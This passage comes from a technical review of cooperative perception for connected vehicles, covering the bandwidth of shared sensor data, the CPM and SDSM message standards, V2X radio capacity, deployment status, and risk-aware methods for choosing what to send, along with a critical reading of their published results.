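A roadside server can avoid guessing, because it can collect reports from many vehicles. Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, describe a server that lists the road users near each vehicle and removes those the vehicle has already reported itself. The remaining ones are probably hidden from it. The server then checks whether each of them is on course to come close, assuming that both parties keep their current speed and direction. With r as their relative position and u as their relative velocity, they are closest after

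t = −(r · u) / (u · u)

If a vehicle and a hidden road user will come within 5 metres of each other in the next 10 seconds, the server sends the road user's details to the vehicle.

In the left-turn example, the server immediately excludes the parked car because the ego vehicle can see it and has reported it. If the oncoming car's lane is 3.5 metres to the side, the oncoming car and the ego vehicle are closest after 2.4 seconds, at 3.5 metres apart, so the server sends a warning. But it would send the same warning if the ego vehicle were going straight on. If the oncoming car is one lane further over, 7 metres to the side, the server sends no warning until the ego vehicle's direction changes as it starts to turn, although the turn will cross that lane as well. *ITS Fairy* didn't test this because all the vehicles at its simulated intersection drove straight ahead.

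Wang, Karlsson and colleagues also describe an earlier method, CCPAV, which does use the paths. It divides a measure of how hidden an object is from the receiving vehicle by the time until their paths meet. If that measure runs from 0 to 1, the fully hidden oncoming car scores 1/2.3 = 0.43 and the parked car, in plain view, scores 0. CCPAV therefore ranks the two cars correctly, and it takes far less computing than Scout. However, it requires another vehicle or sensor to have already detected the oncoming car.

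| Method | What it scores | Uses the planned path | Uses time to conflict | Covers a road user nobody has reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SRA-CP*'s label formula | Known road users | No | No | No |
| Scout | Hidden areas | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a phantom |
| Vision-language model | Objects that block the view | Yes, described in words | No | Yes |
| *ITS Fairy* | Road users others have reported | No, only the current direction | Only as a 10-second limit | No |
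| CCPAV | Road users others have reported | Yes | Yes | No |

Scout and CCPAV could be combined. The ego vehicle would use phantoms to decide which areas to ask about, and the responder would use real positions and speeds to decide what to report first.

### Does one scenario in a thousand need help?

In *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (2024), a vehicle requests outside data only when its own sensors don't provide enough information. This approach saves the most when such requests are rarely needed, and Liu and colleagues state that only 0.1% of driving scenarios require cooperative perception.

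They take the figure from their group's earlier paper, *Real-time identification of cooperative perception necessity in road traffic scenarios* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), but don't explain what counts as a scenario or how many the estimate covers. According to Wang, Karlsson and colleagues, the earlier paper's method uses observations from roadside equipment to determine whether a road user needs help, based on the risk of collision and whether anyone is in the blind spot. The 0.1% is presumably the share of cases the method flagged. Ma and colleagues cite the same work for the more cautious claim that vehicles don't need outside information in most driving scenarios.

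The figure's meaning depends on its unit. If it is a share of driving time, a car needs help for 3.6 seconds in every hour. If it is a share of encounters with other road users, and a car in a city has 500 of these an hour, it needs help about once every two hours. The share probably also varies a great deal by place, and would be lower at a junction with a clear view than on a street of parked vans outside a school.

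Roadside equipment can also often detect whether a blind zone is occupied, which the car cannot do. The car therefore has to request help with empty blind zones too. If the estimate counts only occupied ones, it measures how often help would have made a difference and understates how often cars would request it. Suppose one in 50 risky blind zones hides someone on a conflicting path. If help is needed in 0.1% of scenarios, cars would request it in 5% of them, and a radio network designed for the lower figure would receive 50 times as many requests as planned.

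## What connected vehicles can send and what the radio channel can carry

How many requests a radio network can handle depends on the size of each reply. In the food-truck scene, the blue car could send the hatchback its lidar points, the features its neural network computed from them, or a single entry giving the child's position and speed. A full lidar sweep is thousands of times larger than that entry.

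### Points, features or objects

In early fusion, vehicles share raw sensor data, and the receiver runs its own detector on the combined data. It can find objects that neither vehicle would have recognised alone, such as a cyclist who returned only a few laser points to each. But a lidar with 128 beams that measures 1,024 directions per turn produces up to 131,072 points. At 16 bytes per point, that is 2.1 MB per turn, or 168 Mbit/s at ten turns a second. The receiver also needs the data format and the sensor's exact position, and the two vehicles' clocks must be closely synchronised.

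In intermediate fusion, the sender runs the first part of its neural network and transmits the result, usually a bird's-eye-view grid of features. The receiver merges this grid with its own and completes the detection. The features can preserve weak evidence, such as a shape that might be a pedestrian, which the sender alone would have discarded. However, only a network trained to interpret these features can use them. Cars from different manufacturers, or from the same manufacturer but with different software versions, may not be able to use each other's features.

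In late fusion, each vehicle runs its own detection and shares a list of the objects it found. This needs only a common message format, coordinate system and clock, so different makes of car can take part. The receiver gets only what the sender detected, so if the blue car's detector misses the child, she won't be on the list sent to the hatchback. Huang and colleagues consider late fusion less suitable for occluded scenes because it discards so much detail. That loss matters most when each vehicle sees only part of an object. It matters less here, because the blue car has a clear view of the child and the hatchback mostly needs her position and speed to brake.

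| What vehicles share | Typical size per sender | What the receiver can recover | What both vehicles need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | About 2 MB per sweep | Anything the sensor recorded | Known sensor format and position, closely matched clocks |
| Neural features | 0.06 to 10 MB per frame | Objects, including some the sender was unsure about | Compatible neural networks, matched positions and clocks |
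| Object list | A few hundred bytes to about 2 KB | Only the objects the sender detected | A common message standard, matched positions and clocks |

The range for features comes from six published methods that *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested on recordings from three cars and a roadside unit.

### Two megabytes, twenty times a second

A grid of 200 by 200 cells, with 25 features per cell and 2 bytes per feature, takes up 2 MB. If one vehicle sends 20 of these grids a second, it needs

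2 MB × 8 bits per byte × 20 = 320 Mbit/s

An object message is much smaller. In *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026) count 32 bytes of basic information about the message and its sender, 16 bytes of network headers, 89 bytes of security data and 13 bytes for each object. A message listing 20 objects takes 397 bytes. Once a second, the message also includes a full security certificate and a description of the sender's sensors, which bring it to 549 bytes. At ten messages a second, the total is 33 kbit/s, and the feature stream is almost 10,000 times larger.

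More detailed object descriptions take more data. *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 121-byte header and 52 bytes per object, so the same 20 objects take 1,161 bytes per message, or 93 kbit/s. The feature stream is still about 3,400 times larger.

### The European and North American messages

Europe's format is the Collective Perception Message (CPM). *Collective Perception Service* (2023), a European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) specification, divides it into containers. The first gives the time and the sender's position, and another describes the sending vehicle or roadside unit. Optional containers describe the sender's sensors and the areas they can perceive. The last lists the detected objects, each with an identifier, a measurement time and a position. Speed, acceleration, orientation, dimensions and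 type are optional, which helps explain why estimates of the bytes needed per object vary so much.

The North American counterpart is the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM), which SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) defines for vehicles and roadside units. An SDSM gives each object's type, position, velocity and dimensions, according to *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026). Lusvarghi and colleagues report that both standards allow a vehicle to include every object it detects.

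ETSI also sets default rules for leaving objects out. The sender checks its object list every 0.1 to 1 second and applies different rules to different road users:

| Road user | When the next message includes it |
|---|---|
| Car, truck or motorcyclist | It is newly detected, has moved more than 4 metres, has changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s, has changed direction by at least 4 degrees, or has gone unreported for 1 second |
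| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | It is newly detected, or anyone in this group has gone unreported for 0.5 seconds, in which case the message should include the whole group |

*Generation Rules for the Collective Perception Service* (Garlichs, Günther and Wolf, 2019) takes its distance and speed thresholds from an older message in which cars report their own movement. If a car checks these thresholds every 0.1 seconds, it reports an oncoming car at 15 m/s every 0.3 seconds, because the oncoming car has then moved more than 4 metres. It reports a parked car once a second.

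The rules work well for a child who runs into the blue car's view, because the next message includes any newly detected pedestrian. An object must also score more than 3 out of 15 for detection quality, but a first detection with 60% confidence scores 8.

A child who has been standing in view and suddenly starts to run is a harder case, because she isn't newly detected and the pedestrian rule has no trigger for a change in speed. If the blue car has just reported her standing still, its next report of her could come half a second later. In the earlier example at 50 km/h, the hatchback had just under 0.6 seconds for the whole exchange. ETSI lets senders replace these default inclusion rules with their own, but recommends the defaults for vehicles.

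### Reporting that an area is empty

A message that lists no cars in a hidden lane doesn't show whether the lane is empty or unobserved, and a car's own object list has the same limitation. Garlichs and colleagues noted in 2019 that reporting when sensors have checked an area and detected nothing is valuable for safety.

An early draft of the European cooperative perception message had a container for an optional list of free areas within the sensors' range, according to *Generation of Cooperative Perception Messages for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2019). A contributor to ETSI's public code repository later deleted the file that defined the container.

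The 2023 version lets the receiver work out which areas are empty. Suppose the blue car reports a sensor range of 80 metres and one parked van. The hatchback draws lines from the blue car's sensor past the corners of the van and treats the shadow behind the van as unknown. It treats the rest of the covered area as empty wherever the blue car has reported no object, with the confidence the blue car has stated. If the blue car can see part of the ground behind the van, it can add a "perception region" that overrides the calculated shadow. These fields amount to a coverage map, a compact message showing which areas a vehicle can currently see.

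The calculation can go wrong if the receiver treats each message as complete. The inclusion rules leave out a parked car for up to a second at a time, so the hatchback has to store earlier reports or it will mark occupied ground as empty. The blue car may also have detected something that scored too low to report.

A draft revision that Jasja Tijink uploaded to the repository includes a "clearance profile", which would let a sender state explicitly that a region contains no unreported object above a given size, and give the probability that it missed one. A planner that tracks where hidden road users could be, as in *Foresee the Unseen*, could use this statement to treat a lane its own sensors can't see as clear. The draft is unfinished, and its comments still include questions about what some of the terms mean.

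SAE International's public summary of the North American standard mentions only detected objects. If the message has no field for observed empty space, a car that receives an SDSM listing no oncoming traffic can't tell whether the lane is clear or no sensor has observed it.

### Direct radio and network links

Vehicles can exchange these messages in three main ways. The oldest is direct short-range radio based on Wi-Fi. Its standard, IEEE 802.11p, dates from 2010 and underlies the European system, ITS-G5. Each radio listens and transmits when the channel is quiet. The standard uses 10 MHz channels at around 5.9 GHz, with raw data rates of 3 to 27 Mbit/s. A newer version, 802.11bd, allows channels of up to 40 MHz and a peak of 200 Mbit/s, and its radios can still communicate with the older ones.

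Cellular sidelink, the direct form of cellular V2X (C-V2X), uses mobile-phone technology but sends messages straight from one vehicle to another. It comes in a 4G version, LTE-V2X, and a 5G version, NR-V2X. When no base station assigns time slots, each vehicle listens for free ones and reserves them at regular intervals for its next few messages. This suits regular messages of constant size better than perception messages, which vary in size as objects come and go, because a message too large for its reservation needs a new one. Two vehicles can also reserve the same slots, and their messages may then collide several times in a row.

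A network link sends data through a base station, often to a server that combines reports from many vehicles, as in *ITS Fairy*. The link can reach vehicles beyond direct radio range, but it needs mobile coverage, and the data travels a longer route. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* uses direct radio for warnings about pedestrians and the 5G network only for low-priority management data.

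The 320 Mbit/s stream exceeds every peak rate listed here for a direct radio. The 5G sidelink channel that Todisco and colleagues simulated is 20 MHz wide and carries at most 1,180 bytes in each half-millisecond slot. Even if vehicles filled every slot and no transmissions collided, they would share about 19 Mbit/s.

### What a real channel carried

Wu and colleagues measured how much data gets through in practice. They fitted three cars and a roadside unit with commercial LTE-V2X radios and drove the cars in busy traffic at intersections, highway ramps and parking lots. They split the data into 2,100-byte pieces and sent one every millisecond, which would have delivered 16.8 Mbit/s if every piece had arrived on time.

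The channel carried far less. The smallest feature messages came from a method called CoSDH. Data from the three senders totaled 178.5 KB per frame and took 893 milliseconds to arrive, which Yang, Xu and Yang (2026) calculate in *Fresh, Not Full* as 1.6 Mbit/s. The sizes and times for the other methods imply rates between about 0.6 and 2.2 Mbit/s. At 1.6 Mbit/s, a single 2 MB frame takes 10 seconds to send, and a stream of 20 such frames per second would need 200 such channels.

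The delays largely determined which method worked best. The table shows AP50 for cars when one car received features from the two other cars and the roadside unit:

| Method | Data per frame | Time to send | AP50 with an unlimited network | AP50 over the real radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12.4 s | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 0.81 | 0.56 |
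| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |

A car using only its own lidar scored 0.18 to 0.24, so V2VNet's 30 MB of data brought almost no benefit when sent over the real radio. CoSDH scored lowest of the four methods with an unlimited network and highest over the real radio. Published comparisons that assume unlimited bandwidth can therefore rank these methods in the wrong order.

The other three methods did much better than a car on its own, even with data that arrived seconds late. But AP50 counts parked and moving cars equally, and old data can still be accurate for parked cars.

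The 1.6 Mbit/s figure comes from one model of 4G radio, one set of test sites and four participants, and the measured rate varied as the cars moved and competed for the channel, so it isn't a fixed limit for cellular sidelink. A 5G radio on a wider channel should be faster, but carrying the 2 MB stream from even one vehicle would require 200 times the 1.6 Mbit/s rate.

### When every vehicle transmits

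Object lists easily fit the channel when few vehicles send them, but they can fill it in dense traffic. Todisco and colleagues simulated a congested six-lane highway with 150 vehicles per kilometre, all equipped to send messages. If each vehicle sends ten messages a second, every kilometre of road produces 1,500 messages a second, and the channel has 2,000 slots a second. If each message filled a slot, the vehicles along 1.3 kilometres of highway would use the whole channel. Messages of up to 400 bytes fit two to a slot, so at that size it would take the vehicles along 2.7 kilometres to fill the channel.

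Those distances assume that messages fit perfectly into the available slots, but real vehicles choose their own slots, and their messages sometimes collide. In the simulation, sending every detected object ten times a second delivered the most useful information to vehicles close to the sender. It also kept the channel so busy that reception fell fastest with distance. Sending less often extended the range but gave nearby vehicles fewer updates.

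Much of this radio traffic is repetitive because dozens of cars in a jam can all report the same truck. Small messages also waste capacity. Todisco and colleagues count 150 bytes in a message about one pedestrian, of which 13 describe the pedestrian. One remedy, described by Thandavarayan, Sepulcre and colleagues in *Scalable Cooperative Perception for Connected and Automated Driving*, is to predict which objects will be due in the next message and include them in the current one. ETSI's 2023 rules allow this for vehicles and motorcyclists.

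Congestion control is the last resort. Each radio measures the channel busy ratio, the share of the channel's resources it has sensed in use over the last 100 milliseconds, and tracks how much it has transmitted over the last second. It discards a new message if its own use exceeds a limit that depends on the busy ratio and the message's priority.

Lusvarghi and colleagues simulated this on a 10 MHz channel in a grid of city streets 2 kilometres square. Each vehicle sent its position, its planned path and a list of detected objects ten times a second. With about 30 detected objects per vehicle, the three messages totalled 2,209 bytes, or 177 kbit/s per vehicle. Radios began discarding messages when there were fewer than 50 connected vehicles in the whole area. As the number of connected vehicles grew, the average gap between successive messages from the same sender reached up to 800 milliseconds,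 during which the hatchback travels 11 metres at 50 km/h.

Garlichs and colleagues point out that congestion control limits a radio's use of the channel regardless of what its messages contain. If two messages have the same priority, congestion control is as likely to discard one that reports a running child as one that lists only parked cars. The sending software therefore has to decide what is worth reporting before the message reaches the radio. According to Todisco and colleagues, an early 2026 draft of the European standard puts the most valuable objects first and limits their number to what the channel can carry.

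### Deployment in late 2026

The available spectrum differs by region. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules in November 2024 that reserve 30 MHz, from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz, for cellular V2X and phase out the older Wi-Fi-based radios. A 2020 European Commission decision covers 60 MHz, from 5.875 to 5.935 GHz, for safety-related road and urban rail systems, and leaves the choice of technology open. China assigned 20 MHz to LTE-V2X in 2018. At the efficiency of the channel Todisco and colleagues simulated, the American allocation would carry about 28 Mbit/s, less than a tenth of one 320 Mbit/s feature stream.

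Europe has the largest documented fleet. Todisco and colleagues report that manufacturers have sold more than 2 million vehicles there with ITS-G5 radios. But a car with a radio doesn't necessarily share what its sensors detect. In the first phase of deployment, which the industry calls Day 1, cars broadcast their own position and movement, along with warnings about events such as roadworks. A Day 1 car hidden behind a truck can broadcast its own position, but not that of a child its sensors have detected. Sharing detected objects belongs to Day 2, and the standard for it is still changing. Neumann (2024) wrote in *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers* that the industry did not yet consider the 2023 version ready for production.

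The United States and China are choosing cellular V2X as their only technology for direct communication, though Todisco and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two countries will use the 4G or the 5G version. Cellular and Wi-Fi-based radios can't decode each other's messages, so a car built for one region may need different hardware in another.

Much of the documented American work on sensor sharing is research and pilot projects. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has studied how a camera at an intersection with traffic lights could use the SDSM to warn a vehicle about a pedestrian hidden from its view. A pilot project in downtown Tampa showed that messages about pedestrians could work alongside the other messages that connected vehicles exchange. Utah has used roadside units in daily operation, but to give snowplows priority at traffic lights rather than to share sensor data.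 The national target for equipping intersections by 2028 counts those with V2X radios, whether or not they have sensors that detect pedestrians.

Todisco and colleagues also mention several collective perception pilots in China but do not say how many vehicles or roadside units take part. They say that the deployment of connected transport systems in general is still in its infancy and that sharing detected objects still needs large-scale field trials.

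Robotaxis have sensors that could supply useful data, but there is little public evidence that they exchange sensor data with other road users. Wu and colleagues write that today's autonomous vehicles rely on their own sensors and operate as "solitary entities". This is a general description, not a survey of operators, so it doesn't rule out robotaxis receiving roadside data in some of the Chinese pilots. The standards don't require them to cooperate either. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) states that it isn't meant to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

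## Choosing what to send when bandwidth is limited

4G radios carried about 1.6 Mbit/s in road tests. At ten frames a second, that is 20 KB per frame, shared by every sender in range, while a single feature grid takes 2 MB. Most of a grid describes empty ground and cars that the receiver can detect on its own, so a sender could drop nearly all of it without harm if it could identify which 1% to keep.

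### Sending the cells that seem to contain something

In *Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022), cooperating vehicles share the parts of their grids most likely to contain objects, rather than sharing every part equally. Each vehicle's detector already computes a confidence between 0 and 1 that each cell contains an object. The vehicle sends features only for its highest-scoring cells, as many as the channel allows.

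Each message also carries a request map, whose value in each cell is 1 minus the sender's confidence in that cell. In the first round, no vehicle has another's request map, so every vehicle broadcasts to all the others. In later rounds, a sender multiplies its confidence in each cell by the receiver's request for that cell and sends the cells with the highest products.

Suppose the blue car is 90% confident that it has detected the child behind the food truck, and the hatchback's confidence for that cell is 5%. The product is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86. For a parked car that both vehicles have detected, the product might be 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.10, so the blue car doesn't send it. But a car in a driveway that the hatchback can't see, and will never meet, scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and ranks above the child.

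Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the request map also can't distinguish empty cells from hidden ones, because both can have low confidence. The hatchback therefore requests data on the clear road ahead as strongly as on the space behind the truck.

On simulated drives, the method matched the accuracy of earlier methods with over 100,000 times less data. On the only real-world recordings in the tests, the reduction was 105-fold. That would reduce the 320 Mbit/s stream from the previous section to about 3 Mbit/s, about twice what the road-test radios carried.

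### One left turn with SRA-CP

Liu and colleagues designed SRA-CP to take danger into account as well. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left, a truck blocks its view of an approaching car, and a connected car waiting in the side road can see that car.

All connected vehicles regularly broadcast their position, speed and coverage map, even before any of them needs help. Liu and colleagues call the bandwidth this uses negligible but don't give the map's size. If the map used their detector's grid of 704 by 192 cells, each 40 centimetres wide, it would take 17 KB at one bit per cell. Sending it ten times a second would use 1.35 Mbit/s, most of what the road-test radios carried. Cells 1.6 metres wide would reduce the map to about 1 KB and the data rate to 84 kbit/s, and compression could reduce both further.

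The ego vehicle then estimates the risk of its own blind zones. If the risk behind the truck exceeds a threshold, it searches the coverage maps for a vehicle that can see the hidden lane. The car in the side road has a clear view, but a car queuing behind the ego vehicle does not, because the truck blocks its view too. If no connected vehicle can help, the ego vehicle relies on its own sensors and may have to keep waiting.

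The ego vehicle sends the side-road car a request containing its position, its blind zone and its risk map. The side-road car's network also uses the ego vehicle's planned path and speed, so the request presumably includes these too, although the paper does not list them.

The side-road car converts its lidar points to the ego vehicle's coordinates, computes features from them and gives every cell two scores. The spatial score, s, measures how much the cell would help detection, and the risk score, r, measures how much it matters to the ego vehicle's safety. The paper's formula for a cell's value, slightly rearranged, is

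g = r × (αs + (1 − α)o)

Here o is 1 if the cell is in the ego vehicle's blind zone and 0 if it isn't, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With α at 0.5, the ranking might look like this:

| What the cell contains | Spatial score | Risk score | In the blind zone? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden oncoming car | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.76 |
| Oncoming car in plain view | 0.9 | 0.8 | No | 0.36 |
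| Hidden car in a driveway | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.10 |

The driveway car, which Where2comm would have ranked near the top, is now last.

Elsewhere, the paper describes a looser rule, in which the partner picks the top cells by each score separately and sends any cell on either list. Liu and colleagues probably used this rule in their tests, because they call the version they tested "Union". Under this rule, the partner could still send the driveway car because of its high spatial score.

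When the reply arrives, the ego vehicle merges it cell by cell. For each cell a partner sent, the network weights the partner's features using a learned comparison with the ego vehicle's own. It then adds the weighted features to the ego vehicle's and detects objects in the combined grid. If no reply arrives, it uses the ego vehicle's features alone.

### What fits into 5 KB

The number of cells a partner can send is

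K = floor((B − h) / (b_idx + C × b_feat))

where B is the byte budget, h is the size of the message header, b_idx is the number of bytes that identify a cell, C is the number of features per cell and b_feat is the number of bytes per feature. "Floor" means rounding down to a whole number.

Liu and colleagues' detector has 256 features per cell, but they don't state the byte sizes. Suppose the budget is 5,000 bytes, the header takes 40, each cell's index takes 4 and each feature takes 2. Then

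K = floor((5,000 − 40) / (4 + 256 × 2)) = floor(4,960 / 516) = 9

If each cell is 1.6 metres wide, a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide touches at least six of them, so nine cells can cover one car and little else. Storing each feature in 1 byte is less precise but raises K to 19, enough for up to three cars.

At 20 messages a second, a budget of 5 KB per message uses 0.8 Mbit/s, half of what the road-test radios carried. That would work for one sender, but not for a junction full of them.

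### How well the selection worked

Liu and colleagues trained and tested SRA-CP on separate scenarios from OPV2V, a set of simulated drives. They compared it with full sharing, no sharing, Where2comm and a method that picked cells at random. All the selective methods sent 20% of the full volume. The table shows AP for all objects and for the riskiest ones (risk score above 0.4). AP70 requires a box overlap of at least 0.7.

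| Method | AP50, all objects | AP70, all objects | AP70, riskiest objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 0.896 | 0.800 | 0.470 |
| SRA-CP | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.470 |
| Where2comm | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.418 |
| Random cells | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.324 |
| No sharing | 0.791 | 0.626 | 0.311 |

SRA-CP and Where2comm perform almost equally well when all objects are counted. For the riskiest objects, SRA-CP performs as well as full sharing, while Where2comm achieves about two-thirds of the gain from sharing.

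The paper claims a 15% improvement over selection without risk awareness. In the last column, the values are 0.470 against 0.418, a relative gain of 12.6% before rounding. This is the largest gain in nine comparisons with Where2comm across different risk thresholds and box overlaps, and the others range from 2% to 9%.

The 20% volume is also far too large for the radios in the road tests. It is 400 KB of a 2 MB frame, which would take 2 seconds to send at 1.6 Mbit/s. With a 5 KB budget, SRA-CP's AP70 for the riskiest objects falls to 0.374. Full sharing raises the score from 0.311 to 0.470, so 5 KB provides only about 40% of that gain.

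Even so, the selection rule matters when the budget is tight. At 5 KB, choosing cells by spatial score alone recovers 12% of the gain, and choosing by risk alone recovers 27%. Using both also recovers 27% if blind zones get no extra weight, and 40% if they do.

Liu and colleagues also report that, for objects with a risk score above 0.2, SRA-CP needs 1.3 KB per frame to reach an AP50 of 0.75, while Where2comm needs 3.3 KB. That target is easy, though, because a car with no shared data already reaches 0.736.

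More seriously, SRA-CP's risk tests include only objects that its own formula rates as risky. In the earlier left-turn example, that formula gave a parked car a risk score of 0.70 and an oncoming car on a collision course 0.21. With a threshold of 0.4, the test would include the parked car and leave out the oncoming one. A method trained to find objects that score high on this formula should do well on these tests, whether or not those objects are the most dangerous.

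The paper is also inconsistent about how it applies the threshold, filtering objects by their true labels in one place and by the network's predicted risk in another. If it used the predictions, an object that the network wrongly rated as harmless would be excluded from the test instead of counting as a miss.

The tests also didn't measure driving outcomes. In one illustrated left turn, SRA-CP recovered a hidden car more reliably than selection by spatial score or risk alone. The ego vehicle never used that detection to decide whether to turn, so the experiment doesn't show whether SRA-CP prevents collisions or shortens waits.

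### Requests or broadcasts

A broadcast reaches every vehicle in range at once without a request, but *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (2025) warns that repeated reports of the same objects can crowd out or delay new and critical information. According to Todisco and colleagues, the proposed remedies leave out objects that vehicles have reported too often, that have barely moved, that are far from the sender or that the sender has detected with low confidence. The last rule is risky because a van that half hides a child may lower the sender's confidence that she is there.

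Requests avoid repetition, but each reply is large. A 5 KB reply takes as many bytes as about 12 broadcast messages listing 20 objects each. SRA-CP's routine coverage map, though coarse, uses 84 kbit/s, compared with 33 kbit/s for broadcasting the object list. SRA-CP uses far less data than full feature sharing, but probably more than an object broadcast. However, features can preserve weak evidence that an object list would leave out.

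A reply is also less reusable than a broadcast, because the side-road car computes its features in one ego vehicle's coordinates and selects them for that vehicle's blind zone. If three cars are waiting to turn left, the side-road car may have to prepare three replies about the same lane.

Requests also take time, and Liu and colleagues report bytes but not delays. An ego vehicle waiting to turn left can spare a second for the exchange. The hatchback approaching the food truck at 50 km/h has less than 0.6 seconds, so it would be better for the blue car to report the child without waiting for a request.

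Choosing a partner gets harder as more vehicles are connected. *SV2V-RSim* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated scenes with an average of 16.2 vehicles that could share data, compared with about 3 in OPV2V. Sixteen vehicles each sending 5 KB ten times a second would need 6.4 Mbit/s, four times what the road-test radios carried. SRA-CP's results therefore provide little evidence about choosing among many partners.

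*BEVCooper* (2025) describes methods that learn which neighbours to request data from, based on the confidence or accuracy of their earlier detections. These methods have to keep trying unfamiliar neighbours as well as using those that have helped before. Past usefulness can also be misleading at a junction, because a car that had an excellent view a few seconds ago may now be behind a bus. A coverage map avoids this problem by showing the car's current view.

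Ma and colleagues' software chooses a partner by calculating where each connected vehicle would appear in the ego vehicle's camera image and picking the one that overlaps most with the blind zone. This is often the truck blocking the view, which is a sensible choice if it has a radio and sensors facing the right way. The ego vehicle then sends its partner a specific question in words, so the two vehicles don't need matching neural features.

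In tests, the exchange succeeded more than 90% of the time. If the software found 80% of the risky blind zones, in line with its overall accuracy, and got useful answers for 90% of those, the ego vehicle would get the information it needed for 72% of all risky blind zones.

### Leaving out what the receiver already knows

A sender can send even less data if it knows what the receiver has already detected. *Object Perceptibility Prediction for Transmission Load Reduction in Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative Perception* (Lv et al., 2022) describes a neural network that uses an object's position, size, angle and visibility to estimate whether a car's own detector will find the object. A roadside unit then broadcasts only the objects that nearby cars will probably miss.

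The predictions were right 93% of the time on real recordings, compared with 68% for always predicting that the car would find the object. In a traffic simulation, the method cut the number of messages by 55%. Accuracy fell to about 83% in the worst scenes, which were often crowded, so Lv and colleagues added a rule to send everything when many vehicles are close together. The rule raised average accuracy to 95% and nearly eliminated the differences between scenes, but the method then cut messages by only 45%.

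The network relied mostly on size and position. Removing the object's size from the input lowered accuracy to 85%, but removing the data on how much of the object was hidden hardly changed it. High accuracy on these recordings is therefore weak evidence that the method can identify objects behind a truck.

When a roadside unit predicts which objects a car will detect, the type of error matters more than overall accuracy. If the unit wrongly expects the car to miss an object, it sends an unnecessary message, but if it wrongly expects the car to detect the object, it may withhold the one message the car needs.

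*ITS Fairy* describes other ways to estimate what information a receiver already has. AutoCast calculates whether each object is visible from a neighbour's position and relevant to the neighbour's planned path. Another method records the messages each neighbour has probably received and sends a new report only if it would change the neighbour's estimates.

ITS Fairy's server checks which objects each vehicle has reported, so it doesn't have to model the vehicle's sensors. If a vehicle has detected a car but hasn't reported it, the server may send an unnecessary message, which does little harm. The server can also fail to send a necessary message if a vehicle reports a car that then disappears behind a bus. While the old report remains in its history, the server counts the car as detected and sends nothing.

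In a simulated four-way intersection at 50 km/h, the server's help kept the predicted time to closest approach at 3.8 seconds or more in all 100 encounters. Without help, the typical minimum was at most 0.03 seconds. But the software can calculate this time only once it knows about both vehicles, so earlier information improves the measure almost automatically. The paper reports no collision rates and doesn't measure how much data the selection saves compared with forwarding every nearby object.

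The same idea works for neural features. *Rate-Distortion Optimized Communication for Collaborative Perception* (2025) estimates how much of a sender's feature information the receiver already has and selects the parts that add something new. It also uses shorter codes for features that often matter for detection.

### Choosing data that could change the plan

Some methods choose what to send based on how it affects the driving plan, because new information isn't always useful. A car hidden in a driveway, for example, is new to the ego vehicle but doesn't affect whether the ego vehicle can turn left.

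Scout, the method by Zheng and colleagues that places a phantom in each blind zone, requests raw lidar points from the riskiest zones until it reaches the bandwidth limit. In simulated unprotected left turns, Scout scored 0.73 for success and speed, while Where2comm and two newer feature-sharing methods scored 0.64 to 0.66.

This is stronger evidence than a detection score because the simulated car had to complete the turn. But the gap is about as large as the spread in the other methods' results, which was 0.06 to 0.09. The simulation also allowed up to 450 KB every half-second, which would take 2.25 seconds to send at the rate the road-test radios achieved.

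Lusvarghi and colleagues simulated a network in which vehicles share information only about objects that can influence a receiver's driving decisions. The network benefited most when few objects mattered to each vehicle, so the savings are larger on quiet roads than at complex junctions, where a vehicle may depend on many hidden road users at once.

*APLaW-V2X* (2026) evaluates shared data by the quality of the resulting plan. Each message is 1,057 bytes, and the system uses about 2 KB a second, half as much as the object broadcast's 33 kbit/s (about 4 KB a second). It used more data than an earlier cooperative planner that also worked without a map, which needed about 1.4 KB a second, but it produced better plans. The average distance from the reference path fell from 0.89 to 0.83 metres, and the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.09% to 0.01%.

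### When the selector overlooks a danger

Sending everything can overload the channel. Selecting what to send can use the channel well, but it depends on predicting what will matter, and a wrong prediction can leave out a person the car is about to hit.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient 3D Object Detection for Vehicle-Infrastructure Collaboration via Risk-Intent Selection*, report results that show how this can happen. In their method, RiSe, a vehicle tells a roadside unit what it intends to do, and the unit sends features only from areas that it predicts will matter. They tested RiSe on a dataset of safety-critical scenes. The table gives AP as a percentage:

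| Method | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Average of six classes | Share of full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 37.0 | 17.4 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 0% |
| Full sharing | 44.1 | 16.4 | 30.9 | 28.5 | 100% |
| Where2comm | 44.3 | 16.9 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 1.19% |
| RiSe | 49.3 | 20.4 | 29.6 | 33.4 | 0.71% |

RiSe has the best average, ahead of full sharing, perhaps because irrelevant features make the receiver's network less accurate. But it is worse at detecting pedestrians than Where2comm or full sharing. The average doesn't show this, and it matters because pedestrians are the people a car is most likely to injure badly.

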